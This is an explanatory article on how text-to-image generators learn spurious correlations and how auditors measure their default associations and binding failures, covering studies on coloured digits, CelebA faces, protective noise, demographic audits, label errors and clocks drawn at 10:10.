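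The pictures were the same at every level of hiding, so nobody could have predicted which models would fail by counting the red and blue triangles in the training set. Anyone auditing a real generator against its training data should therefore check how often captions mention an attribute as well as how often the pictures show it. For example, captions that mention a surgeon's gender mainly when she is a woman could by themselves lead a model to treat "surgeon" as meaning a man.

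### Full, uneven and partial coverage

Park and colleagues left out one of four combinations. Gaudi and colleagues varied the coverage more widely in *CoInD*, using handwritten digits in ten colours, which gives 100 combinations. In one dataset, every combination was equally common. In an uneven one, each digit appeared in its two usual colours half the time and in the other eight the rest of the time. In a partial one, each digit appeared only in its usual colours. The 9 had only one usual colour, so the training data covered 19 combinations.

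They requested combinations in two ways. A direct request gives the model both attributes at once, such as "4" and "cyan". The other method has the model estimate separately how each attribute should change the picture, then adds the changes together, which works only if the model treats the attributes as independent. The table gives the success rate (the share of pictures with both requested attributes) and the independence violation (the divergence score, where lower is better). For the partial dataset, the success rates cover only combinations absent from training.

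| Coverage in training | Violation, standard model | Violation, with added term | Direct request, standard model | Built from parts, standard model | Built from parts, with added term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full and equal | 0.16 | 0.10 | 99.98% | 98.15% | 99.99% |
| Uneven | 0.30 | 0.15 | 99.98% | 86.10% | 99.95% |
| Partial | 2.75 | 1.17 | 33.14% | 7.40% | 52.38% |

Asking the model trained on uneven data for a 4 in each of the ten colours would have revealed no problem. Direct requests failed only when combinations were missing from the training data. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) reports a similar result for single concepts that appear at least once in training. Whether a model learned them depended on scene complexity and dataset size, not on how unevenly the concepts occurred.

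But imbalance can be harmful. *Skews in the Phenomenon Space Hinder Generalization in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) varied how evenly objects appeared in the top and bottom positions. Models always reached perfect accuracy on their training examples, but both missing and unbalanced pairings lowered accuracy on test examples. These results probably differ from Gaudi and colleagues' because their uneven dataset still contained every combination they tested.

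The added term in the table is a second penalty during training. The usual loss rewards accurate denoising, and *CoInD* adds:

penalty = λ · ‖ε(i, j) − ε(i) − ε(j) + ε(∅)‖²

For each training picture, the model estimates the noise four times: given attributes i and j together, given each one alone, and given neither (∅). The penalty is zero when the effect of asking for both attributes equals the sum of their separate effects. λ sets the weight of the penalty.

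Gaudi and colleagues show why it helps with an example that has only two numbers per picture. Two attributes can each be −1 or +1, which puts four clusters of points at the corners of a square, and the training data lacks the cluster at (+1, +1). A standard model has seen a first attribute of +1 only in the cluster at (+1, −1), and a second attribute of +1 only in the one at (−1, +1). When the sampler combines the two, the points land between those clusters. If the model has to treat the attributes as independent, the missing centre follows from the other three:

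(+1, −1) + (−1, +1) − (−1, −1) = (+1, +1)

In Park and colleagues' terms, a small blue circle is a large blue one plus a small red one minus a large red one.

On the partial digits, the penalty also raised the success rate of direct requests for unseen combinations from 33% to 69%. Training a separate model for each attribute helped much less, with 11% success when the sampler combined them. This makes sense, because a model trained only to draw 4s is still trained on 4s in just two colours.

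The 52% in the table is an average over unseen combinations, some of which succeeded more than 90% of the time and others almost never. Some failed digits contained colour from a combination the model had seen. At high values of λ, the penalty was so strong that the model satisfied independence by ignoring the request and drawing digits at random. A low violation score therefore doesn't by itself show that a model works, and an auditor should report it together with the success rate.

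Gaudi and colleagues also requested a 4 without naming a colour, to test which colours the models associate with it by default. They measured the variety of colours in bits, where ten equally common colours would score 3.32. After training on the uneven dataset, the standard model scored 1.71 and the model with the penalty scored 2.63. A model that reproduced the colour proportions in the training data would score about 3.0. The standard model therefore seems to have amplified the correlation, although it could draw a 4 in any colour on request. The sampling settings may explain part of the amplification.

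### Smiling men

The method made much less difference for faces than for digits. The same researchers trained models on CelebA with the smiling men removed. When asked directly for a smiling man, the standard model succeeded 2.5% of the time and the model with the penalty succeeded 8.6% of the time. The penalty also made the pictures look more realistic. But when the sampler treated "smiling" and "male" as separate conditions and combined them, the penalty slightly lowered the success rate, from 10.6% to 8.8%. Using a separate model for each attribute worked better than either, at 24.2%.

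The pictures help explain the failures. When Gaudi and colleagues increased the strength of the smile, the standard model added long hair and earrings to the men, because every smiling person in its training data was a woman. The penalty largely prevented this.

They also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the same portraits. Success on "smiling" combined with "male" rose from 14% to 49% with the penalty, while success on direct requests barely changed (57% and 59%). This is a weaker test of unseen combinations, because Stable Diffusion had almost certainly seen many smiling men before the fine-tuning.

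Models don't always fail on combinations missing from their training data. In a dataset of simple three-dimensional scenes with six attributes, a standard model drew unseen combinations correctly in 96% of direct requests. Its training data contained only a limited set of combinations but included every value of every attribute. The training objective may matter as well as the data. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025), which tests new combinations of shapes and facial attributes, emphasises the importance of continuous objectives.

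### A name that comes to mean noise

The experiments above used attributes that anyone could see. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking and Red-Teaming Protective Perturbation in Personalized Diffusion Models*, studied a correlation that is hard to notice. A personalised model is an image generator trained further on a few photographs of one person, together with a rare word, such as "sks", that serves as the person's name. Some people add faint, carefully designed noise to their photographs to stop others from using them to train such a model.

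Liu and colleagues found that the noise works by creating a shortcut, in which the model associates the rare word with the noise and learns less about the face. They used photographs of four people and measured how closely the generated faces matched the real ones, on a scale from −1 to 1. The score was −0.13 after training on clean photographs and −0.67 after training on photographs with the most damaging of seven kinds of noise. A score for picture quality, on a similar scale, fell from 0.15 to −0.52. Since the face-matching score was below zero even with clean photographs, the numbers are useful mainly for comparison.

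Random noise of the same strength didn't cause this harm. It would also have been present in every training photograph, so a perfect correlation can't explain the difference. Liu and colleagues looked for the cause in CLIP, a model that places pictures and text in a shared space and supplies the text encoder for many image generators. The designed noise moved the photographs away from descriptions of a person and towards descriptions of noise. They argue that the rare word had little meaning, so the image generator used it to account for the mismatch, and that the noise was easier to learn than a face.

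The generated portraits were often more distorted than the training photographs, which suggests that the model had learned something more general than the exact noise pattern. The evidence that the noise acts through CLIP is less direct. Harmful noise and a shift in CLIP's space occur together, but a proper test would change the shift while keeping the rest of the noise the same.

The experiment supports the distinction between a correlation in the data and a shortcut in the model. Both kinds of noise accompanied the name, but the model learned only one as part of the name's meaning. An auditor who knew only how often each kind appeared would have expected the same result from both.

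### Classifying a picture is not composing one

These failures may seem to conflict with the results of Li and colleagues, whose generative method scored 79.4% on the worst group in Waterbirds, against 32.2% for an ordinary classifier. It also did better on portraits where hair colour correlated with gender (69.4% against 50.5%) and on tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data (90.8% against 78.3%).

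Li and colleagues tested several explanations for the advantage of generative classifiers, including on a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not. They compared two models of the same design and size. The one that predicted the label from the text had 35.7% accuracy on the worst group, while the one that predicted the text from the label had 61.4%. The second model's overall accuracy was lower, at 79.8% compared with 91.4%. A third model, trained to predict the text and then the label, scored only 35.4% on the worst group, so learning to generate text was not enough. The advantage came from having to predict the whole text given the label. During training, the ordinary classifier soon stopped learning from comments that followed the correlation, while the generative one kept learning from them.

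This doesn't contradict the other experiments, because a model can know a correlation and still classify well. Suppose a generator has learned that 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. It receives a picture of a gull in a forest, and the two labels are equally common. The background favours "landbird" by 19 to 1. But the model has also learned what gulls look like, and suppose the bird itself favours "waterbird" by 1,000 to 1. If the background and the bird's appearance are independent within each label, the evidence combines as follows:

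odds of waterbird = (0.05 / 0.95) × 1,000 ≈ 53 to 1

The model gives the right answer, even though it would draw 95% of waterbirds over water. When it starts a new picture, there is no bird yet to outweigh the correlation.

A generator faces a further difficulty when it is explicitly asked for a combination such as a waterbird in a forest. It has to get every denoising step roughly right for a combination it may never have seen, whereas a classifier only has to rank the labels for an existing picture, and can do so with quite poor estimates as long as the right label scores highest. Li and colleagues gave their models only the class label and never asked for specific combinations, so their results don't show whether the models could have produced them.

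### Limits of toy data

Planted correlations are easy to judge partly because the experimenter decides in advance that they are spurious. In *CoInD*, for example, Gaudi and colleagues made digits and colours independent by design. An experimenter cannot decide in the same way whether a generator should show a wheelchair when asked for a disabled person.

The attributes are also few and simple. Park and colleagues acknowledge that real concepts are often hierarchical or describe relations between things, and that their findings come mainly from synthetic data. Some newer experiments use larger sets of combinations. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) trains on 120 of 160 combinations of digit, digit colour and background colour, and on 51 of 74 combinations of facial attributes. Even these sets are fixed in advance, whereas users of a released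 generator can ask for anything.

Simple pictures also leave out much of what makes real shortcuts hard to find. *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models* (2025) uses them to reduce the risk of unplanned correlations, which makes the cause of a failure clearer. But in real photographs of surgeons, gender may correlate with age, clothing, lighting and the wording of the caption all at once. An experiment that varies one of these can show that it can create an association, but not how much it contributes when the others are present.

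The sizes of the effects also don't carry over to other settings. Standard models drew 96% of unseen combinations correctly in simple three-dimensional scenes, 33% with coloured digits and 2.5% with smiling men. The datasets differ in too many ways to say which difference matters most, and none of these figures predicts how a large commercial model would do. The figures of 6,000 and 8,000 training steps don't predict this either, because they come from networks that took about 20 minutes to train.

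For most pairs of everyday attributes, a released generator has probably seen at least a few examples of each combination. It would then resemble the model trained on uneven digits, which drew every combination on request but produced too little variety when no colour was specified. Rarer pairs may be closer to the partial dataset. The experiments can't show which case a given pair falls into, because that depends on training pictures and captions that outsiders usually can't inspect.

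## Counting what image generators produce by default

An output-sampling audit measures a generator's default associations by asking it for many pictures and counting what appears in them.

### From prompts to frequencies

The auditor begins with prompts that name a concept and leave the attribute of interest open. Many audits use a template such as "a photo of a [profession]". *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses short scenes such as "a person sprinting on a track field". Writing an open prompt is harder than it looks. Four language models, shown the paper's neutral prompts one at a time, labelled only 74% to 89% of them as neutral.

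The auditor then generates many pictures per prompt, each from different starting noise, and labels them. People can label a few hundred pictures, but for thousands auditors mostly rely on software. A face classifier such as DeepFace estimates gender, race and age. A visual question-answering model produces text answers to questions about a picture. An object detector lists the objects it detects and their locations.

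Counting comes next. Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Is What You Ask For What You Get?*, present a method called Concept2Concept, which computes two frequencies from N prompts with K pictures each:

P(c) = pictures that contain concept c / (N × K)

P(c, c′) = pictures that contain both c and c′ / (N × K)

A detector that recognises 500 concepts produces almost 125,000 pairs, far too many to read through. Abdel Magid and colleagues sort them with three measures from association mining, the search for items that often occur together. The standard definitions are:

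support = P(c, c′)

confidence (from c to c′) = P(c, c′) / P(c)

lift = P(c, c′) / (P(c) × P(c′))

Suppose an auditor generates 100 pictures for each of ten professions. Glasses appear in 200 of the 1,000 pictures, including 60 of the 100 programmers. For "programmer" and "glasses", the support is 60/1,000 = 0.06 and the confidence is 60/100 = 0.6. The lift is 0.06 / (0.1 × 0.2) = 3, so glasses are three times as common among the programmers as in the whole set.

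Each measure can mislead on its own. If 95% of the pictures for every profession show a shirt, the confidence from "programmer" to "shirt" is 0.95, but the lift is 1 because programmers are shown in shirts no more often than anyone else. If a parrot appears in just two pictures, both of programmers, the lift is 10, but the support is only 0.002, which is too low for the auditor to make much of the lift.

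Concept2Concept also measures how much a concept's frequency varies between prompts, by dividing the standard deviation of its rates by its average rate. The result is zero for the shirts and about 0.67 for the glasses, assuming the glasses appear equally often in images of the other nine professions. A low value suggests that the generator produces the concept by default, and a high value suggests that particular prompts trigger it.

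The last step is to compare these numbers with a reference distribution, such as employment statistics or a collection of photographs.

### The first demographic audits

The early audits counted attributes chosen in advance. In *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, Naik and Nushi (2023) used human and automated labels to examine gender, race, age and geography in DALL-E 2 and the first version of Stable Diffusion.

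Another audit from that year, Stable Bias by Luccioni, Akiki, Mitchell and Jernite, asked for portraits of people in many professions. Abdel Magid and colleagues report that women appeared in 31% of the audit's pictures. They repeated the test with Stable Diffusion 2.1, using prompts of the form "Portrait photo of a [adjective] [profession]" and a question-answering model to identify each person's gender, and found women in 28% of the pictures. In US labour data, the share of women was 47%.

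The replication makes it unlikely that the low figure came from one team's way of labelling. The size of the gap is less certain. Abdel Magid and colleagues used the same 47% for a second audit with a different list of professions, so it is probably the share of women in the whole workforce. A list with many engineering jobs and few nursing jobs would give a share below 47% even if the generator matched the real share of women in every profession.

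The researchers had less success replicating the second audit, Try Before You Bias, which had reported 32% women. They found 20%, and they think the likely reason is that many of the pictures contained no detectable person. A question-answering model asked "What is this person's gender?" may well name a gender even when the picture shows no person, so auditors should probably check for a person first.

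Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Generative Models*, looked for skewed outputs without any outside statistics. They generated 500 pictures for each of 51 prompts and calculated the entropy of the labels:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of pictures with label i. An even split between men and women gives 1, and pictures of only one gender give 0. Chen and colleagues counted a prompt as biased if its gender entropy fell below 0.8, which happens when the rarer gender makes up less than about 24% of the pictures. (They don't give the base of the logarithm, but with natural logarithms an even split would score only 0.69 and every prompt would fail.)

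By this test, 51% of the prompts were biased by gender in Stable Diffusion 1.5, 41% in version 2.1 and 51% in the later SDXL. Across the same three models, the share of prompts biased by race fell from 47% to 27%, while the share biased by age rose from 24% to 35%. Prompts that mentioned hair colour or hairstyle tended to produce images of women, perhaps because captions describe women's hair more often than men's. Entropy would not have shown that these prompts favoured women, since it measures only how uneven the outputs are.

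### Current commercial models

Recent audits still find strong defaults, but not always the ones early studies suggest. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, tested the versions of Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 available in January 2026. He generated 400 pictures per model for each of four prompts that most people would treat as interchangeable. The table gives the percentage of pictures that DeepFace labelled as men.

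| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

Overall, Google's model produced 94% women and OpenAI's produced 71% men. Pooling the two would give 62% women, a milder imbalance than either model has. The defaults for race were nearly the same, and DeepFace labelled about 96% of each model's people as white. It's unclear why the word "someone" reversed the gender default in GPT Image 1.5. The cause could be an association in the model or a change that OpenAI's software makes to the prompt before the model receives it.

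Both companies have since released newer models, and Dai and colleagues tested these in September 2026. GPT Image 2, Nano Banana 2, Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3 all drew a white couple when given a prompt about a woman in a wedding dress beside a groom. An AI judge also scored, from 0 to 5, how closely pictures for 1,831 neutral prompts matched a known stereotype. Average scores ranged from 3.16 for Nano Banana 2 to 3.49 for GPT Image 2.

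We can't infer much about ordinary prompts from those averages, because Dai and colleagues started with 4,705 candidates and kept the ones for which Qwen-Image leaned towards the stereotype. Qwen-Image averaged 1.62 on the full set and 3.39 on the prompts they kept. To check that the kept prompts hadn't just scored high by chance, they looked at new pictures for 300 kept and 300 rejected prompts. Of the kept prompts, 61% leaned towards the stereotype again, compared with 9% of the rejected ones. So the benchmark shows that the newest generators have strong defaults in some scenes, but it doesn't measure how common those scenes are. The figure for Nano Banana 2 also leaves out the 21% of requests for which it returned no picture.

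Newer versions show little sign of steady improvement. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compares four generations of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations, with 100 pictures per occupation and model. On average, the share of women in the pictures was 20 to 46 percentage points below their share in US labour statistics. Women are 48% of scientists in those statistics, but 82% to 99% of the generated scientists were men. GPT-image-1 seemed slightly less biased in an exploratory test on five occupations.

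Companies' models also respond differently when a prompt asks for diversity. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), a pilot study of five occupations, reports that Imagen 4 produced a much more varied set of people, DALL·E 3 changed little, and Grok-2 Image often overcorrected, producing people who were uniform in a different way.

The broadest recent audit, *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026), measured attractiveness, an attribute that most lists leave out. It generated 51,300 faces with 27 systems released between 2022 and 2026, using prompts that gave details such as occupation, sex and nationality but never mentioned looks. People rated the attractiveness of a sample of these faces and of real photographs from 1 to 7. The photographs averaged 3.10, and the faces from all 23 generators with enough rated pictures averaged higher, by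 0.34 to 2.06 points. Because this default applies to people in general rather than to any one profession, an audit that only compared surgeons with teachers would miss it.

### Looking for attributes nobody listed

An auditor who checks only for gender, race and age will not discover that a generator draws programmers with glasses. *TIBET* (Chinchure, Shukla and colleagues, 2023) calls such associations incidental correlations, distinguishes them from societal biases, and presents a tool to look for both.

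TIBET asks a language model which biases a particular prompt might bring out, and has it write counterfactual prompts for each one. For "a philosopher", one axis is culture and one counterfactual is a Native American philosopher. The generator then makes 48 pictures for the original prompt and 48 for each counterfactual. A question-answering model describes them, and TIBET compares how often each word occurs in the two sets of descriptions:

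similarity = Σ min(wᵢ, wᵢ′) / Σ max(wᵢ, wᵢ′)

Here wᵢ and wᵢ′ are the frequencies of word i in the two sets. The score is 1 if the frequencies match exactly and 0 if the sets share no words. If the original pictures are much closer to one counterfactual than to the others, the prompt has a strong default. For "a philosopher", Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew mostly Greek philosophers. In the Native American set, only "man" and "serious" remained among the five most frequent words.

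TIBET measures the default by taking the average distance of the similarity scores from their mean and dividing it by its largest possible value. Across 11 occupations, Stable Diffusion 1.5 averaged 0.56 for similarity to the male counterfactual and 0.44 for similarity to the female one. A single prompt with those scores would get 0.06 / 0.5 = 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. The similarity scores cover everything in the descriptions, so 0.56 does not mean that 56% of the pictures showed men.

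The method depends on the language model suggesting the right biases. Chinchure and colleagues asked people which biases might apply to 100 prompts. People agreed with 90% of the model's suggestions, but it had suggested only 54% of the biases they considered relevant. It had suggested 87% of the relevant societal biases, so it seems to have missed mainly incidental correlations, which a fixed list would miss too. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025), which includes a later account of TIBET, adds that some suggested biases may be meaningless or hallucinated.

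OpenBias, which D'Incà and colleagues published in 2024, applies a similar idea to a whole collection of captions. *Trustworthy Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) describes the method. A language model reads each caption and proposes possible biases. For each bias, it also lists the classes, such as "man" and "woman", and writes a question to distinguish them. The generator then makes several images from each caption, starting from different noise each time. A question-answering model answers the questions for each image, and the spread of answers shows how strong the bias is.

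*MineTheGap* (2025), which presents a competing method, gives examples of biases that OpenBias missed, including a caption for which the pictures showed only the socks. It also reports that OpenBias proposed only 19 distinct biases for a set of 200 prompts, 50 for each of four generators. The comparison favours MineTheGap because its own search selected those prompts. Still, OpenBias relies on a language model that reads only the caption, so it is unsurprising that it missed the bias about socks.

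Abdel Magid and colleagues make the same objection to TIBET and OpenBias. A question-answering model reports only on what it is asked, so the audit covers only the listed questions, even if a machine wrote them. In their method, Concept2Concept, an object detector called Florence-2 describes each picture without a list of questions and locates the things it mentions. The auditor then looks for patterns.

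One test combined three ages with three actions in prompts such as "a photo of a young person jogging". Women appeared in about 60% of the jogging pictures, while men appeared in about 80% of the running pictures. Clothing also differed between the two actions. (The paper reports 300 pictures in one place and about 3,000 in another, which would fit 300 for each of the nine prompts.) The test has no outside reference, but "jogging" and "running" are close enough in meaning to compare with each other. A general preference for men or women would affect both, so the difference must come from the words.

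They also asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "a person with a disability" 100 times, and nearly every picture contained a wheelchair. "A chronic illness" often produced people in hospital beds with their faces covered, and "cerebral palsy" mostly produced young boys. For "a limb difference", the detector often found shorts, and sticks tended to appear with them. An auditor would be unlikely to have included sticks in a list of objects to look for. When the researchers looked at the pictures, the sticks resembled branches, which the model may have drawn as crutches.

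Some of the surprises came from the model misinterpreting a word. Abdel Magid and colleagues examined an existing set of images made by prompting Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ImageNet class names. "Turnstile" had produced pictures of the band Turnstile, and "redbone", a breed of hound, had produced people. They found these classes because dreadlocks kept appearing with beanies, masks and skis, and asking about the gender or race of "a turnstile" would not have exposed the mistake.

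The same method turned up sexualised pictures in Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of generated pictures that users had chosen over alternatives. Some came from prompts such as "An asian woman", which didn't call for sexual content. The dataset also contained child sexual abuse material. Its creators had filtered the dataset with a list of forbidden words, and they took it offline when Abdel Magid and colleagues told them what it contained.

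Open-ended detection has its own limits. When Abdel Magid and colleagues ran five detectors on the jogging and running pictures, the lists of concepts differed, even for two detectors that received the same captions. They preferred Florence-2 partly because it found the most distinct concepts, but false detections also raise that count. Object detectors also miss artistic style, such as Van Gogh's brushwork, because it is spread over the whole canvas and they can't draw a box around it.

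### Comparing 32,000 visual concepts

In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) define their concepts without words. They took 10,000 captioned pictures from LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images used to train many generators, and used four older models to generate a new picture for each caption. They then passed the real and generated pictures through DINOv2, a separate vision model, and used a sparse autoencoder to express its activity as 32,000 features. Many of these features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as palm trees.

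For each feature k, they compared its average strength in the two sets:

δ(k) = σ(average in generated pictures − average in real pictures)

The function σ maps the difference to a value between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means no difference. Bohacek and colleagues call a concept exaggerated if its value is above 0.9 and suppressed if it is below 0.1.

Although this study uses a sparse autoencoder, it is still an audit of outputs. The features come from running DINOv2 on finished pictures, and the researchers treat the generators as black boxes. A strong palm-tree feature shows that the picture contains something like a palm tree, but not how the generator represents palm trees or what made it draw one.

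Several of the clearest results concern backgrounds. The generators exaggerated wood textures and palm trees, and all four failed to reproduce plain white space on documents, even when the caption specified it. They also put heavy, almost solid black shadows under animals, while the shadows in real photographs were subtler and more varied.

Among the most extreme scores, more concepts were suppressed than exaggerated, and rare concepts tended to have the largest errors. Stable Diffusion 1.5's scores had a correlation of 0.82 with those of version 2.1, but only 0.41 with PixArt's and 0.46 with Kandinsky's. Some failures were specific to one model, such as Kandinsky's tendency to leave out pans. The shared failures may come from the training data, and the others from how each developer built and trained its model.

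Each generated picture has a real counterpart with the same caption, so the captions can't favour palm trees in one set over the other. This makes the exaggerated concepts fairly good evidence of amplification from dataset to outputs, though 10,000 pictures are a tiny sample of LAION-5B. Because δ averages over all the captions, it can show that there are too many palm trees but not whether they came from "beach", "holiday" or "hotel". An auditor would need to find that word before calling the palm trees a shortcut.

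Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that the method will miss any concept that DINOv2 represents poorly. DINOv2 might also respond differently to generated pictures than to photographs of the same thing, which could make a concept look exaggerated or suppressed when only the picture's texture differs.

### Errors in the labels

Every result so far depends on the labels. Chen and colleagues had people check their question-answering model, and found that it was right about gender 93.8% of the time, race 92.3% and age 84.5%. Errors of that size matter most when the outputs are very uneven. If a labeller is equally accurate for men and women, with accuracy a, and the true share of women is p, the audit will report:

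reported share = a × p + (1 − a) × (1 − p)

With a = 0.938 and a true share of 10% women, the reported share is 15%, because the labeller mislabels more men as women than women as men. These errors make a skewed generator look more balanced than it is, but an auditor who knows the accuracy can calculate the true share from the reported one. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy differed between groups by only about one percentage point, so this simple correction would be reasonable for their data.

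Labeling errors that are unequal between groups are more dangerous because they can create a skew. *Newer Is Not Fairer* used DeepFace for all its labels and reports that 57.6% of the pictures for historically female occupations showed men. That would be a remarkable reversal of a stereotype, but a classifier that often mistakes women for men would produce the same number, so someone should check a sample of the pictures by eye before relying on the figure.

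Methods that compare whole sets of pictures can tolerate some labelling errors. Chinchure and colleagues estimated that their labelling model was wrong 18% of the time. In simulations, errors at that rate changed TIBET's similarity scores by about 5% and its bias scores by about 13%. But the simulated errors were independent, whereas a real labeller probably makes the same mistake on similar pictures.

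Using a second labeller at least shows how much the results depend on the choice of labeller. Dai and colleagues asked two AI judges whether each of Qwen-Image's neutral pictures showed the stereotype, its opposite or neither. One judge found the stereotype in 52.5% of the pictures and the other in 37.0%. The direction of the default is much more certain than its size, because the judges gave opposite answers for only 0.8% of the pictures and differed mostly in how readily they answered "neither".

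Some attributes can't be reliably read from a picture. For sexual orientation, nationality, disability and socioeconomic status, both judges answered "neither" for more than 70% of the neutral pictures. Even when the prompt named the attribute, the judges seldom recognised it. Dai and colleagues point out that a low rate of stereotypes in these categories therefore doesn't show that the generator avoids stereotypes. They now keep these prompts only as diagnostic cases.

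Lighting and make-up affect measured skin tone, even though it seems more objective than race. Balestri corrected each picture's colours using its background and measured only the skin, leaving out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips. The people in Gemini's pictures still had darker measured skin than those in GPT's. He also noticed that women often had blush or warm make-up on their cheeks, while men more often had flat, cool or high-contrast light. He judged this gender difference in photographic style by eye and did not count how often it occurred. It also undermines the skin-tone result, because Gemini drew far more women than GPT did and some of the apparent difference in pigment may be blush.

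Alvero and colleagues measured the attractiveness of Midjourney's faces with both software and human raters, and the two methods gave opposite trends. Between versions 6 and 8, the gap between the generated faces and ordinary photographs fell from 0.88 to 0.36 standard deviations in the software's scores, but grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points on the human raters' scale. The researchers had trained the software on real photographs, and suspect that it misses what people find appealing in newer synthetic faces. They used the human ratings for claims about how attractive people find the faces, and the software for comparing systems and groups.

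Alvero and colleagues also ran the software on real photographs to see how far it favoured white faces. On the two main measures, white people scored higher than Black people by 0.23 and 0.38 standardised units in photographs, and by 0.61 and 0.74 in generated pictures. A constant bias in the software would affect both comparisons equally, so it can't account for the larger gap in the generated faces. They acknowledge that the check would not catch software in which the same flattering light raises a white face's score more than a Black face's.

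Even careful human labels of gender and ethnicity record only how someone looks to others. For *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023) had three people label each person in a large set of web photographs. They measured the labelers' agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.89 for gender, 0.41 for ethnicity and 0.24 for six skin tones. Merging the skin tones into "lighter" and "darker" raised agreement to 0.59 but lost detail.

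Garcia and colleagues took several precautions that work equally well for generated pictures. They cropped each photograph to the person before asking labellers about gender or ethnicity, so that the surroundings couldn't suggest an answer, and let them answer "unsure". They used the majority label, marked cases with no majority as disagreements, and published the labellers' ages, genders, nationalities and skin tones. Nearly three quarters of the labellers were from the United States and most had light skin, so their agreement about ethnicity may partly reflect a shared background.

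A generated person has no actual gender or ethnicity, as Abdel Magid and colleagues note, so labels can't be checked against a true answer as they could be for a photograph of a real person. A result of "94% women" means only that a particular classifier, or a particular group of people, would take 94% of the generated people for women. That is enough to show a default, because viewers will see the images in much the same way, but auditors should report whose perception they measured.

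## Asking image generators for unusual combinations

Counting what appears in the outputs for a plain prompt shows what a generator adds by default. To find out whether the association persists when the prompt asks for something else, an auditor has to request an unusual combination. If a generator puts nearly every duck on water, for example, the auditor could request "a duck in a library."

### Building a fair test

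One bad picture of a duck in a library doesn't prove binding, because the generator may be poor at drawing libraries or at combining any two things. To test for these problems, the auditor also requests a usual combination of the same form, such as "a duck on a pond", and each part alone. The auditor then requests a library containing something that is rare there but has no fixed setting of its own, such as a suitcase. For the unusual request, the auditor scores each requested attribute separately, then both together, and records whether the default appeared.

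The table gives invented results for two models, with 100 pictures per prompt.

| Prompt | What the auditor counts | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a duck" | Duck | 99% | 98% |
| "a duck" | Water | 92% | 91% |
| "a library" | Library | 98% | 97% |
| "a suitcase" | Suitcase | 99% | 98% |
| "a duck on a pond" | Both | 98% | 95% |
| "a suitcase in a library" | Both | 94% | 60% |
| "a duck in a library" | Duck | 97% | 78% |
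| "a duck in a library" | Library | 58% | 79% |
| "a duck in a library" | Both | 55% | 57% |
| "a duck in a library" | Water | 41% | 3% |

An auditor who looked only at how often both the duck and the library appeared would rate the models about equal. But model C has no trouble putting a suitcase in a library. When it fails with the duck, it leaves out the library and usually draws water. Model D does almost as badly with the suitcase, loses the duck as often as the library, and hardly ever adds water. A rough measure of binding is the drop from the neutral combination to the unusual one:

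extra failures = p(both | neutral combination) − p(both | unusual combination)

This gives 94 − 55 = 39 percentage points for model C. For model D it gives 60 − 57 = 3, which could easily be chance. Model D's 95% on the pond prompt is weak evidence of its ability to combine things, since its training data probably included many images of ducks on ponds.

In *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026) gave image generators paired prompts for 1,092 scenarios. The ordinary prompt follows the laws of nature, while the altered one changes a law and describes the visible result. On a scale from 0 to 1, Nano Banana Pro's average score fell from 0.93 on ordinary prompts to 0.76 on altered ones, and Qwen-Image's fell from 0.80 to 0.38. If the ordinary picture scored below 0.5, the researchers set the altered picture's score to zero. This check is sensible, but it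 exaggerates the drop by including scenes that the model couldn't draw in either version. It would be better to leave those scenes out of both averages.

### Clocks and wine glasses

Clocks make a good test because the correct answer is objective. Advertisements usually show watches at 10:10, and generators tend to do the same. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues, 2026) tested four older models, including SDXL and Flux.1. Fewer than 1% of the clocks had both hands within 6 degrees of the requested time. That is a strict standard, since the minute hand moves 6 degrees in one minute.

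In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) tested newer models in October 2026 by asking for pictures of three clocks, showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. Cazzaniga accepted a minute hand up to five minutes off. Two AI models read the clocks without knowing the requested times, and their readings agreed on whether the clock was right for 96% of the clocks.

When the prompt gave no time, the 20 current models put all three clocks at 10:10 in 69% of the pictures. Writing the times in digits cut that to 21%, but all three clocks showed the right time in only 34% of the pictures. The table shows five of the models. The last column covers prompts that described the hands in words and included a simple drawing of the three dials.

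| Model | Clocks at 10:10, no time given | Pictures fully correct, time in digits | Pictures fully correct, with drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 2.5 Sunburst | 4 of 27 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Seedream 5 Pro | 24 of 27 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| MAI Image 2.5 | 27 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Flux.2 Max | 27 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Ideogram 4.5 | 6 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

Seedream 5 Pro and MAI Image 2.5 have nearly the same default of drawing clocks at 10:10, so an audit of plain prompts would hardly distinguish them. When the prompt named a time, Seedream no longer defaulted to 10:10, but MAI still drew every clock that way. Ideogram also failed every request for a specific time, but it seldom draws 10:10 when the prompt names no time, so its failures probably have another cause.

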